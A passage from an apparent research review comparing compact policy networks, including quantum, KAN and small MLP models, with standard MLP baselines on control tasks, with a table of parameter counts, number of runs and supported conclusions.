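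On the cart-and-pole task, Meyer and colleagues compared networks with about 30 to 17,000 parameters. The best quantum model, with four qubits, was competitive with the best classical one, an MLP with one hidden layer of 16 units. The difference between them was not always significant, whereas earlier work had claimed a quantum advantage on this task. Meyer and colleagues also declined to claim a quantum advantage on the antenna task, partly because they couldn't be sure they had found the best classical network, even after extensive tuning.

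This design required about 40,000 hours of processor time, and the tasks are far simpler than MuJoCo locomotion. But with 100 runs per network, an ordinary comparison of mean returns has 80% power to detect a gap as small as 0.4 standard deviations.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists each comparison with the number of runs for each network. Where a network's size varies by task, the table gives its size for HalfCheetah, or for Ant in the case of the example states.

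| Comparison | New policy | Baseline | Design | Runs | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srouji and colleagues, main test | 492 (evolution strategy) or 764 (PPO) | 5,702 | default baseline | 5 | a much smaller policy can replace the MLP-64 at default settings |
| Srouji and colleagues, ablation | 764 | 662 | near-match, PPO only | 5 | a linear path helps a very small MLP |
| Srouji and colleagues, sweep | best of five widths | best of five widths | sweep of both networks | 5 | large gains on two or three of twelve tasks, no clear difference on the rest |
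| Akrour and colleagues | 378 to 1,488 | 6,544 | default baseline, different training algorithm | 25 | a readable policy can compete with an MLP-64 on some tasks |
| Kich and colleagues | 510 | 5,702 and 1,542 | default baseline and a smaller MLP | 5 | mixed results, with a clear loss on Walker2d |
| Riehl and colleagues | 12 KAN variants | 10 MLP variants | sweep of both families | 10 | faster early learning on small tasks, similar final returns |
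| Bhattasali and colleagues | 2,133 to 2,238 | 100,127 or 108,094 | larger baseline | 3 against 1 | a tiny circuit can produce natural gaits; no ranking by return |
| Lee and Yu, humanoid walking | 921,996 | 527,244 and 922,092 | default and enlarged baselines | 5 | extra parameters alone do not explain PRISM's gain under these settings |
| Meyer and colleagues | 313 and 437 | 387, 1,283 and 4,611 | sweep of both families | 100 | the quantum model beats an MLP of similar size, but not the largest MLP |
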